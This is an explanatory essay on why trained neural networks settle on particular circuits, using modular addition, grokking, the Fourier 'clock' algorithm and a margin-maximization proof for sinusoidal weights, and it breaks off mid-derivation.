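# Why neural networks learn the circuits they do: explaining the origin of features from the inductive biases of training

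## The question: many circuits fit the data, and training picks one

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on examples, not from rules written by a programmer. For most tasks, many different internal computations would reproduce the examples equally well, yet training keeps arriving at the same few. The usual toy problem for studying this is arithmetic on a clock. Edelman, Morwani and colleagues (2023) introduce it in *Where Do Features Come From?* by asking what time it is five hours after 9am.

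A person can work out what time it is five hours after 9am in several ways. They can count up from nine (10, 11, 12, 1, 2), remembering that 1 comes after 12, or add 9 and 5 to get 14 and then subtract 12. They can also picture a clock face and turn the hour hand through five hours, or remember the answer from having met the question before. All four methods give 2pm, so nobody could tell from the answer alone which one was used. A neural network could, in principle, use any of them.

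### Networks and training

A network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, often with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. The most common such function, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the last layer gives one score for each possible answer. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

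The weights start random. The loss measures how badly the network does on the training examples. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent computes which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves each one a small step that way, and repeats this thousands of times. Engineers often add weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all the weights a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if the updates that lower the loss keep enlarging it.

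This procedure doesn't specify a method for solving the task. To find out which method a trained network uses, researchers have to examine its internals, which they describe in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network's weights or internal activity encode. For example, a network that sorts photographs might encode the presence of a vertical edge. A circuit is a set of units and weights that together carry out one identifiable computation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires a feature to have a causal effect, meaning that turning it up or down changes what the network does.

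An inductive bias is whatever makes training prefer one setting of the weights over others that fit the examples equally well. Theorists have studied inductive biases for years, mostly to explain why networks succeed on new data. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) remark in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that it can be far from obvious how to use those results to predict which solution a particular network will reach on a particular task.

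### Modular addition as a task for a network

Modular addition, written (a + b) mod p, means adding two integers a and b and keeping the remainder after dividing by a number p. Adding hours on a clock is the case p = 12. Researchers mostly use a prime p, such as 113.

The network receives each number as a one-hot input, a list of p digits with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. For p = 7, the number 5 becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Nothing in this encoding indicates that 5 lies between 4 and 6, or that it is a quantity at all, so any order the network learns for the numbers must come from the table of answers and the way training works.

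Weights for some of the four methods are easy to write by hand. For memorization, one neuron can have a weight of 1 from the symbol 5 in the first slot, a weight of 1 from the symbol 4 in the second slot, and a constant of −1. Its total is 1 for the pair (5, 4) and zero or less for every other pair, so after ReLU it responds only to that pair, and a connection to the answer 2 produces the correct output. Forty-nine such neurons, one per pair, store the whole table for p = 7.

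Adding and then subtracting takes far fewer neurons. If the first weights are the numbers 0 to 6, a neuron's total is the ordinary sum s = a + b, and three ReLU neurons computing s, s − 6 and s − 7 are enough. The difference between the outputs of the last two is 0 when s is at most 6 and 1 when s is 7 or more, so subtracting seven times that difference from s leaves the remainder r. Scoring each answer c by 2cr − c² then gives the highest score to c = r. The same method works for every p and is right on every pair, including pairs that never appeared in training. Its output weights do get large. For p = 113 they exceed 25,000, while the right answer scores only 1 higher than its neighbours. A programmer would probably choose this circuit, but trained networks contain something else.

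### Grokking

Modular arithmetic became a standard test case because networks learn it in an odd way. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on tables of operations such as addition, division and the composition of permutations, with some of the entries held back. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads a sequence of symbols, moves information between positions with components called attention heads, and then processes each position with a layer of ordinary neurons. The network had to fill in the missing entries, as in a sudoku.

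Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half the table as training data. The network answered the training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On the remaining entries it barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million steps to match its training accuracy. Power and colleagues named this sudden, late success on unseen examples grokking. They found it typical when the training data was close to the minimum that allowed any success at all. The two accuracies rose closer together when there was more data, and the wait grew quickly as the data was reduced. For permutations of five objects, with around 25 to 30 percent of the table as training data, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50 percent. On some tables the network never generalized. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorized the training examples, even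 when given 95 percent of the entries.

Power and colleagues also got a first look inside a network trained on modular addition. When they plotted its output weights in two dimensions, the numbers formed a ring, which was clearer in networks trained with weight decay.

The evidence on how much grokking depends on weight decay is more mixed than many summaries suggest. Weight decay helped more than any other adjustment that Power and colleagues tried, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the alternatives. Yet the million-step division run used none. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, reports that its networks never grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay or some other form of regularization. The two results need not conflict, because the experiments differ in task, data and length (Nanda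 and colleagues usually stopped at 40,000 passes through the data). An instability in the optimizer may also act partly as a penalty, an idea that Nanda and colleagues cite from earlier research.

### The clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues wanted to know which method the network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and worked backwards from its weights. They found that it added numbers by combining rotations around a circle, like turning a clock hand. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda recalled that finding this took a week and a half of staring at the weights, and refining it took another week or two.

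The algorithm first places each number on a circle. It uses a frequency k, a whole number between 1 and p − 1, to represent the number a as a rotation through the angle 2πka/p. The values cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) determine this rotation, and the network's first weight matrix can store them for every a. It can do the same for b.

Next the two rotations have to combine into one. Writing w for 2πk/p, school trigonometry gives

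cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

This is the hard part for a network because it requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which a weighted sum of inputs cannot do. The attention heads and the nonlinear neurons approximate this product. Wrapping round then needs no extra step, because if a + b overshoots p, the hand has made k extra full turns and points the same way as it would for a + b − p.

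Finally the network scores each candidate answer c by turning the hand back through the angle wc and measuring how closely it returns to its starting position:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) do not depend on the input, so they can be fixed output weights, and this step needs only multiplying by those weights and adding. The score, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), reaches its maximum of 1 when k(a + b − c) is a multiple of p. Since p is prime and k is smaller than p, that happens only when c = (a + b) mod p, whichever k the network uses.

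With p = 7, k = 1, a = 5 and b = 4, the hand turns five sevenths of a circle and then four sevenths more. The total is one full turn plus two sevenths, so the answer should be 2. The first row below shows the scores from this frequency. The second row shows the scores for the same sum at k = 2, where every number turns the hand twice as far, and the third row averages the first two.

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
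|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score at k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Average | −0.56 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.56 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 1 and 3, score 0.62, a gap of 0.38. With k = 2 alone, the gap is also 0.38, but the highest-scoring wrong answers are 5 and 6. Averaging the two frequencies widens the gap to 0.80, because the right answer still scores 1 while the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score lower at the other. Adding k = 3 would give every wrong answer a score of −0.17 and widen the gap to 1.17.

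The size of the gap matters because softmax turns differences between scores into probabilities. If the network first multiplies all its scores by ten, the wrong answers in this example together still get about 4 percent of the probability with one frequency, but less than 0.1 percent with two. The problem is much worse at p = 113, where a single frequency leaves a gap of only about 0.0015. A network could compensate by multiplying its scores by an enormous factor, but that takes large weights, which weight decay penalizes. The networks that Nanda described on the AXRP podcast formed five or six groups of neurons, one for each frequency, and the choice of frequencies was more or less arbitrary.

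### The evidence in the weights

The claim that a network adds numbers by trigonometry is a strange one, and it needs a way of detecting waves in a list of weights. The tool is the discrete Fourier transform. Take the p weights that connect the p possible values of one input to one neuron, and call them u(0), u(1), …, u(p−1). The transform compares this list with a wave that completes k cycles over the p positions:

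û(k) = Σ u(x) · [cos(2πkx/p) − i·sin(2πkx/p)], summed over x = 0, 1, …, p − 1

Here i is the square root of −1, which keeps the cosine and sine parts separate. The size of û(k) gives the strength of frequency k in the list, and its angle gives the phase, the horizontal shift of the wave. For real weights, the frequencies k and p − k carry the same information, so p = 113 leaves 56 distinct frequencies besides the constant. If the weights form a pure cosine, only one of these frequencies has nonzero strength. In the lookup neuron described above, whose weights are a single 1 and otherwise zeros, all frequencies are equally strong. A Fourier feature is a sine or cosine of the input at one frequency.

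In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the first weight matrix had appreciable strength at only six of the 56 frequencies, and the later parts of the network made substantial use of only five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). To test whether the network computed with these frequencies, they traced them through the later layers. Of the 512 neurons in the hidden layer, 433 closely matched a product of sines and cosines at a single frequency, the form that the trigonometric identities require. The matrix from these neurons to the scores reduced, with an error under 0.55 percent, to ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Projecting the neurons' activations onto those directions gave cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which accounted for 93 to 98 percent of the variation. A sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) reproduced 95 percent of the variation in the final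 scores.

The most persuasive evidence came from deleting parts of the network's computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss markedly worse, while deleting everything except those five improved it by 70 percent. When Nanda and colleagues removed only the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability. The network therefore uses the waves to compute its answers, and what remains is mostly noise. The account is incomplete at the level of single neurons, since 79 of the 512 fit it less well, but it is about as thorough as any description of a trained network's method. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same picture with other primes, other amounts of data and more layers. Networks of a different design may combine their sinusoids using another method, called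 the "pizza" algorithm, but they also start from Fourier features.

Knowing the circuit let them watch it form. For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized, and the five frequencies played no part. From then until about pass 9,400, the clock circuit gradually grew while the accuracy curves looked flat. Deleting the five frequencies made the network's answers on its training data worse and worse, which means that it was relying on them even there. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose suddenly only afterwards, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution. Until then, Nanda explained on the AXRP podcast, the memorized part had added so much noise on unseen pairs that it drowned out a circuit that already worked. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise divides grokking into memorization followed by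 two stages of generalization.

### Why sinusoids?

Grokking, or delayed generalization, drew attention to modular addition, but it is a separate puzzle from the choice of circuit, since it can evidently happen without the clock circuit. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic datasets. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, statistical models with no neurons.

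A clock can also form without delayed success on unseen examples. He and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on every pair modulo 23, leaving no unseen examples. Each neuron's weights still settled into a cosine at one frequency, and together the neurons covered all eleven available frequencies. Edelman and colleagues saw much the same modulo 71.

These full-table experiments rule out the explanation that networks learn the clock because it generalizes and a lookup table does not. When training covers every pair, a lookup table is right everywhere, and there are no unseen pairs to generalize to. Even with part of the table missing, the explanation would be a poor one, because gradient descent receives no signal from pairs outside the training set.

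These networks can also learn the lookup table, and every run that groks passes through memorization first. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 80 percent of the pairs for modular addition, after replacing a tenth of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay, the network fitted all of the training data, including the random answers, and scored zero on the pairs it had not seen. With a little weight decay, the same network got nearly everything right. With somewhat more, it discarded the random answers and kept the rule, and with more still, it learned nothing. Morwani and colleagues consider the simplified networks that theorists prefer, whose neurons square their totals instead of applying ReLU. For these networks, they construct weights that give the correct answer for every pair and show no concentration on particular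 frequencies. Training does not end up at such weights, and Morwani and colleagues attribute this to these weights' smaller margin, which is the gap between right and wrong answers relative to the size of the weights.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two questions about circuits. The reverse question is which circuit a trained network contains, and the forward question is why gradient descent produces that circuit from that data. Nanda and colleagues largely answer the reverse question for modular addition. The forward question remains open, because showing that sines and cosines can do the addition does not show that training had to find them. Three neurons could have done the same task by adding and subtracting, and a lookup table would have fitted the training data just as well.

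## What an explanation of a feature's origin must show

### Three questions about one circuit

The reverse question about a trained network is what a circuit computes and whether the network relies on it. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that takes trained networks apart to learn how they work, has methods for answering both parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as splitting the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets three tests for the claim that a pattern of activity represents a property of the input. A simple decoder must be able to read the property from the activity. Removing that information must make the network worse at its task. Inserting it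 when the input lacks the property must make the network more likely to treat the input as having it.

A circuit can pass all of these tests while its origin remains unexplained. For example, suppose a network with one hidden neuron and no nonlinearity is trained to multiply its input x by 4. It multiplies x by a weight w₁ and then multiplies the result by a weight w₂, so any pair with w₁w₂ = 4 does the task, including 1 and 4, 2 and 2, or 0.01 and 400. If training ends at 2 and 2, the hidden neuron computes 2x, and we know the network uses it because setting the neuron to zero makes every output zero. We could have described the neuron's computation and shown that the network uses it just as completely if training had ended at 1 and 4, so these findings don't explain why it ended at 2 and 2.

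There are several possible explanations for why the weights end at 2 and 2. Weight decay favours this pair because it has the smallest sum of squares (8, against 17 for 1 and 4). But gradient descent also gets very close to it without weight decay if both weights start at small positive values. Each weight's step is proportional to the other weight, so when the steps are tiny the two squares grow by equal amounts and the difference between them stays fixed. A third explanation is that small random errors in the weights disturb the output least at 2 and 2, which makes the region of nearly correct weights widest there. To separate these explanations, we have to change the training setup and see where the weights end. If they start at 3.87 and 0, gradient descent without weight decay ends at 4 and 1, because the difference between the squares stays at about 15. With a little weight decay, the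 weights keep drifting until they are equal, just below 2.

Larger networks have far more of this freedom. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every setting of the weights that solves a given task in two-layer linear networks. For a task in which the network learned the positions of several items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that kept the outputs correct but made the hidden activity form the shape of an elephant when plotted. Making the weights as small as possible removes nearly all the freedom, because the training data then fully determine the similarities between items in the hidden layer. Robustness to noise in the weights also forces the hidden layer to reflect the task. Good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not, so neither could explain why such a network has its particular hidden features.

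### Saphra's argument for studying development

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra argues that interpretability researchers pay too much attention to the finished network, and compares them to naturalists before Darwin. Europeans once believed that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being hospitable, and they recognized that the bird was being tricked only once they had an account of how the cuckoo evolved. Saphra argues that trained networks may likewise contain leftovers from early training that no longer have a function, or side effects that never had one.

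In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra notes that image classifiers often develop neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Classifiers perform better when researchers intervene during training to stop these neurons from forming, so their presence doesn't show that the classifier needs them. Saphra also doubts that deleting parts of a finished network is enough to show what those parts do. Removing a neuron may ruin the network's French because the neuron interacts with so much else, even if it has no particular connection to French. She would check whether a structure and an ability appear at the same time in training, and whether they vary together across many runs with different random starts.

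She nearly made this mistake in her own research. She and her coauthors had found that repeated training runs of a text classifier ended in distinct clusters, which generalized differently. But one cluster might have been an earlier stage that slow runs had not yet left. They examined checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and found that the runs at the centre of each cluster settled more firmly into it as training continued, although some other runs moved to the better cluster.

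The argument is convincing, but a history of a circuit is only part of an explanation. In its course material, the interpretability research group Bau Lab asks when a circuit appears, whether it appears suddenly or gradually, and which components come first. It calls this the formation question. Someone could answer all of it and still not know why this circuit formed and another did not. For example, Nanda and colleagues watched the clock circuit form, but that did not explain why the network used sinusoids. Saphra herself writes that causal claims require interventions, and that some simple claims about a network need no history.

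### Six requirements

An explanation of why training produced a circuit must first show, by producing an example, that the same network could have held a different solution. If the architecture can express only one solution, the architecture explains the circuit, not training. Edelman and colleagues raise this worry about networks with squaring neurons, which are well suited to the multiplication that the clock needs. Morwani and colleagues constructed a memorizing solution for these networks, so the architecture does not force the clock.

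The selection principle also needs a definition that doesn't depend on which circuit the network learns. "Networks prefer simple circuits" explains nothing if "simple" just means the kind of circuit networks learn. The sum of squared weights is a better candidate, because we can calculate it as easily for a lookup table as for a clock circuit.

The specific weights must then follow from the principle. In the toy network, minimizing the sum of squares over positive weights has only one solution, 2 and 2. For modular addition, a principle would have to yield sinusoids, and preferably also the frequencies and phases that each neuron uses. Showing that the learned circuit scores better than one or two alternatives isn't enough, because an alternative that nobody considered might score even better.

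Even a correct derivation may describe weights that training never reaches. Edelman and colleagues base their explanation on a theorem about the weights with the lowest possible loss, in the limit where the penalty on the weights shrinks to zero. Real training runs have a fixed penalty and a finite number of steps, and gradient descent is not generally guaranteed to find the lowest loss. A run that settled permanently on other weights would count against the explanation.

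An explanation should also predict what happens when someone changes the data, the architecture or the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). This requirement separates rival explanations better than any other, since they can all fit a single run equally well. The prediction has to come before the result, because it is too easy to find a reason afterwards why the principle favoured whatever happened.

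Finally, an explanation has to state which networks, losses and tasks it covers. The proofs in this field assume particular ones, and a proof about a network with one hidden layer does not automatically extend to a language model. If proponents of an explanation never state its limits, they can dismiss every counterexample as out of scope.

### Four kinds of answer

Some explanations identify the learned circuit as the best solution by some measure. The main example is margin maximization, which holds that training drifts towards the weights with the largest normalized margin. These explanations are good at defining the circuit precisely and predicting specific weights, because an optimization problem can have an exact solution. They are weakest at showing that training reaches that solution. They also explain little about the optimizer's role, unless changing the optimizer changes the quantity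 that training maximizes.

Explanations based on the path of training follow the weights step by step from their random start. They come closest to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi mean by a mechanistic explanation, an unbroken chain from cause to effect, whereas a best-solution account is more like a general law. They need no separate argument that training reaches the solution, because they follow the weights to the end of training. However, the equations are usually too hard to solve without assuming tiny initial weights, infinitely small steps or neurons that hardly interact, so the explanations cover a narrower range of cases. Some calculations also start from weights that already have the form of the final circuit, so they cannot explain where that form came from.

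A third kind of answer is based on parameter volume, the share of all possible weight settings that implement a given solution. If far more settings implement one circuit than another, a search is more likely to find the first. This argument compares circuits, so it tends to meet the requirement that alternatives exist. But it usually predicts a type of solution rather than particular weights. It also needs separate evidence that gradient descent finds solutions roughly in proportion to their volume.

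The remaining approach derives features from the structure of the data, such as its symmetries or co-occurrence statistics. It is well suited to predicting what happens when the data changes and explaining why very different networks learn similar features. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) review evidence that networks with different random starts, architectures and even types of data develop similar internal representations, and that the similarity increases as networks get larger and perform better. They suggest that this may ultimately come from structure shared across datasets, but note that the apparent convergence depends crucially on how researchers measure similarity.

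The training data alone cannot explain why a network learns a particular feature, because different solutions can fit the same data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an example from Shah and colleagues. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to get the label right. Every network that Shah and colleagues trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference. Correlation with the label cannot explain this, since it was perfect for both halves. The explanation has to include which half is easier for a network to learn. The preference may not be absolute, as the 2026 paper reports that a method built around the highest-ranked features does find networks that use the photographs.

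### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues want a general theory of training, which they call learning mechanics by analogy with physics. Weights move under gradients much as objects move under forces, and the theory would describe that motion. It should start from first principles, make quantitative statements and predict simple, repeatable measurements. It should cover the training process, hidden representations and final weights together, without trying to describe everything. They also want it to be intuitive, useful to engineers and explicit about where it breaks down. They accept provisional assumptions about the weights, but the theory must eventually derive them.

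These demands and the six requirements both cover prediction, range and the need to connect a result to actual training. But Simon and colleagues mostly look for laws about coarse quantities, such as the loss averaged over many examples, rather than about individual circuits. The fixed difference between squares in the toy network is a simple case of a law they discuss, which holds in matrix form for deep linear networks and has counterparts in ReLU networks and attention layers.

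Simon and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and their own programme to physics. They say their theory could define and test assumptions that interpretability researchers often leave implicit, such as that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's activity, or that a circuit occupies an identifiable part of the network. They say it could also explain why mechanisms form, and they approvingly cite Saphra's comparison with evolution. Interpretability supplies well-defined things to explain, such as the Fourier features of modular addition. They concede that their mechanics would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. Their open problems include formally defining "feature" and determining whether networks minimize some precise form of complexity.

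They expect a theory of realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted cases, and they accept this to keep the theory simple. This is awkward for the study of circuits, because researchers understand circuits best in small, handcrafted tasks. Learning mechanics could achieve its own goals without explaining the clock.

### A hard case: equal use, unequal strength

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found a pattern that tests all of these ideas. They trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. One output had the easy task of copying a particular input, and another had the hard task of indicating whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. The network learned both tasks perfectly, including on new examples, and each feature determined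 only its own output.

They then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer a linear regression could attribute to each feature. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports over 50 percent for the easy feature and around 5 percent for the hard one. The network could produce the same outputs without this gap, because doubling a signal in the hidden layer and halving the weights that read it leaves the answer unchanged. Lampinen and colleagues could also flip either feature's answer on every test example, without affecting the other answer, by pushing the hidden activity along that feature's direction, and the hard feature needed the smaller push. So we know what the network computes and that it uses both features, but not why one accounts for so much more of the variation.

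The order of learning partly explains why the easy feature dominates. The network learns the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's share of the variation keeps growing long afterwards, especially while the network is improving on the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network fully on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap between their shares narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

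The other part is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To detect that exactly one of two inputs is on, it can check for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate signals, and a regression on the final feature misses some of them. Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement, counting all the variation due to the hard feature's inputs. A large gap remained in networks that had learned both features together, but it vanished in networks that had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature scored slightly higher.

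This meets some of the requirements for an explanation of origin. The alternative solutions do exist, because networks trained in a different order perform equally well with a smaller gap. That result also counts against accounts based only on the best solution or on volume. If training always ended at a single optimum, the order would not matter, unless the runs had stopped before reaching it. However, nobody has derived the ratio of 50 to 5. "Hard" also lacks a single definition. Lampinen and colleagues rely on several overlapping measures, including the size of the smallest ReLU network that can compute the feature and the number of updates needed to learn it. By the second measure, networks learn easy features sooner by definition.

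Attempts to predict how strongly networks represent features have had mixed results. Features present in 10 percent of the examples had weaker representations than equally difficult features present in 50 percent, as one would expect if frequent features receive more updates. Other changes had surprising effects. With the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, the hard feature ended up slightly stronger than the easy one, while the easy feature remained stronger with plain gradient descent on small batches of examples. When trained to classify the colour, texture and shape of a single object, ordinary convolutional networks (a standard design for images) represented colour, the easiest feature, most strongly. ResNets, which add connections that skip layers, represented shape most strongly, even though they too had learned colour first. When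 the images contained three objects and some questions compared them, both designs represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that skip connections may strengthen features that combine information over a larger area, but they proposed this after seeing the results.

The gap also affects how to interpret the evidence that different networks converge on similar features. When Lampinen and colleagues compared hidden layers with a standard similarity measure, two networks trained on the same kind of hard feature could look less similar to each other than to a network trained only on easy features. They therefore suggest that some of the reported convergence may come from the easiest features, which dominate the comparison whether or not they matter most to the networks' computation.

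## Margin maximization and the proof for modular addition

Margin maximization is the most complete explanation so far of why networks use sinusoids to add. Morwani and colleagues prove that every network with the largest normalized margin on modular addition has sinusoidal weights. The argument depends on exactly how we measure the margin.

### Margins and norms

For each training example, the gap is the score of the right answer minus the highest score among the wrong ones. The margin is the smallest gap over all the training examples, so it is positive only if the network gets every one right. In the worked example with p = 7, the clock had a margin of 0.38 with one frequency and 0.80 with two.

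We can't compare circuits by margin alone, because making the weights bigger makes the margin bigger. Morwani and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer, no added constants, and neurons that square their totals. Each neuron has a weight u(a) for every value of the first input, v(b) for every value of the second, and w(c) for every answer. It contributes

(u(a) + v(b))² · w(c)

to the score of answer c, and the network adds up these contributions over all its neurons. Doubling every weight multiplies every score by 2³ = 8. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number t multiplies all its scores by t^ν, for some fixed ν. Here ν = 3. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no constants has ν = 2. In a homogeneous network, enlarging all the weights together never changes which answer wins, so only their proportions matter. The normalized margin is the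 margin after scaling the weights to norm 1, which is the same as the margin divided by the norm to the power ν.

Ordinary weight decay uses the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. Morwani and colleagues instead use the L2,3 norm, which their proof requires. It is the cube root of the sum of the cubes of each neuron's L2 norm. For two neurons whose weights have L2 norms of 3 and 4, the overall L2 norm is 5 and the L2,3 norm is about 4.5.

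### From training to the largest margin

In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved the theorem that connects margins to training. Their training objective is the usual classification loss plus a small number λ times a power of the weights' norm. As λ shrinks to zero, the normalized margin of the weights that minimize this objective approaches the largest value the network can achieve. The theorem holds for any norm and any homogeneous network, provided that some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly.

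When λ is tiny, the best weights are large, and almost all the remaining loss comes from the examples with the smallest gap. For a network with ν = 3, norm ρ and normalized margin γ, this loss is roughly e^(−γρ³). Suppose γρ³ is 20. Weights with the same norm and a 10 percent larger margin would have the same penalty, but their loss would be e^(−22) instead of e^(−20), about a seventh as large. So weights whose margin is noticeably below the maximum can't be the best ones. Wei and colleagues also show that weights whose loss plus penalty is close to the minimum have a margin close to the maximum.

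In a small experiment, they trained a ReLU network twice from the same random start on 200 examples, once with a penalty and once without. The penalty produced a larger margin and better accuracy on new data.

The theorem of Wei and colleagues describes the minimum of the loss, whether or not gradient descent reaches it. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied gradient descent with no penalty. They proved that once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. The weights then grow without bound, the loss goes to zero, and the gap between the smoothed and true margins disappears. Their proof covers gradient descent with small enough steps for smooth networks, including those with squaring neurons, and gradient flow for ReLU networks.

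Lyu and Li's theorem is slightly weaker than the title of their paper suggests. Maximizing the normalized margin is equivalent to finding the smallest weights that give every training example a gap of at least 1. They show that the proportions of the weights approach a stationary point of this problem, also called a KKT point. At such a point, to first order, no small change in the weights reduces their norm while keeping every gap at least 1. The best solution is a stationary point, but so are many worse ones. Lyu and Li acknowledge this and note that it is easy to construct cases in which gradient descent ends with less than the largest margin.

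The process is also very slow. For a network with ν = 3, the norm grows like the cube root of the logarithm of the training time. When Lyu and Li trained an image network on handwritten digits for 10,000 passes, the normalized margin reached about 0.00018 with a fixed step size. Increasing the step size as the loss fell raised it to about 0.0012.

### The argument and the theorem

The explanation of sinusoids rests on three claims:

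1. Training with a small penalty ends close to the weights with the lowest penalized loss.
2. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the normalized margin of those weights approaches the largest possible value.
3. Every network with the largest normalized margin on modular addition consists of neurons that each use a single frequency.

Wei and colleagues proved the claim about vanishing penalties. Morwani and colleagues proved the claim about frequencies and used experiments to support the claim about training.

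Their theorem concerns the squaring network, trained on the complete addition table for a prime p greater than 2, with at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons. The largest normalized margin, using the L2,3 norm, is

√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1))

This is about 0.00258 for p = 23, where the theorem needs at least 88 neurons, and about 0.00046 for p = 71, where it needs 280. In any network that achieves this margin, every neuron with nonzero weights has the form

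u(a) = s·cos(2πka/p + α)

v(b) = s·cos(2πkb/p + β)

w(c) = s·cos(2πkc/p + α + β)

for some size s, frequency k and phases α and β. The output phase must be the sum of the two input phases. Each of the (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

So the theorem determines the shape of the weights but not each neuron's frequency or input phases, which can differ between runs without affecting the margin.

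### Replacing the worst example with an average

A margin is hard to work with because it depends on the worst example, which changes with the weights. Morwani and colleagues get around this by treating the problem as a game. One player chooses the weights, and an opponent who wants the gap to be small chooses how often to test each example. For any fixed set of test frequencies, the smallest gap is at most the average gap, so the best average that any network can achieve with those frequencies is an upper limit on every network's margin.

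Morwani and colleagues look for a network and a schedule that form what they call a certificate pair. The network must have the highest possible average gap on the schedule, and the schedule must include only examples where that network's gap is smallest. The network's margin then equals its average gap, which is the upper limit on any network's margin. Since the addition table is highly symmetric, they guess a schedule that includes every pair equally often.

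The highest wrong score causes a similar difficulty, because a different wrong answer can score highest on each pair. The proof replaces this score with the average score of the p − 1 wrong answers. This can only enlarge the gap, so the upper limit remains valid, and it leaves the gap unchanged when all the wrong answers tie. The task is now to find a network with the largest average gap, the same gap on every pair, and a tie among the wrong answers.

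### Reducing the network to one neuron

The average gap is now a sum of contributions from the neurons, so we can study them one at a time. A neuron of size s contributes s³ times what it would contribute at size 1. If the network's L2,3 norm is 1, the numbers s³ add up to 1, so the average gap is a weighted average of what the neurons would contribute at size 1. It can't exceed the largest contribution that a neuron of size 1 can make, and it reaches that maximum only if every active neuron would contribute the maximum at size 1. Any mixture of such neurons, in any proportions, reaches it.

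The proof uses the L2,3 norm because it allows this freedom to mix neurons. With the L2 norm, the squares of the sizes would add up to 1 instead, and putting all the weight into one neuron would give the highest average. But a single squaring neuron can't add, because its square is never negative and so w(c) ranks the answers in the same order whatever the inputs are. The network with the best average would therefore get most pairs wrong, and the certificate would fail.

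We can find the best neuron by first expanding its square into u(a)² + v(b)² + 2u(a)v(b). u(a)² doesn't depend on b. As b takes each of its values, the right answer takes every possible value, so on average this term raises right and wrong answers equally and cancels out of the gap. The same goes for v(b)², so only 2u(a)v(b)w(c) is left.

Now write u, v and w as sums of waves with the discrete Fourier transform. Products of waves at different frequencies average to zero over the complete table. The average gap becomes

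2/((p − 1)p²) · Σ û(j)·v̂(j)·ŵ(−j), summed over j = 1, …, p − 1

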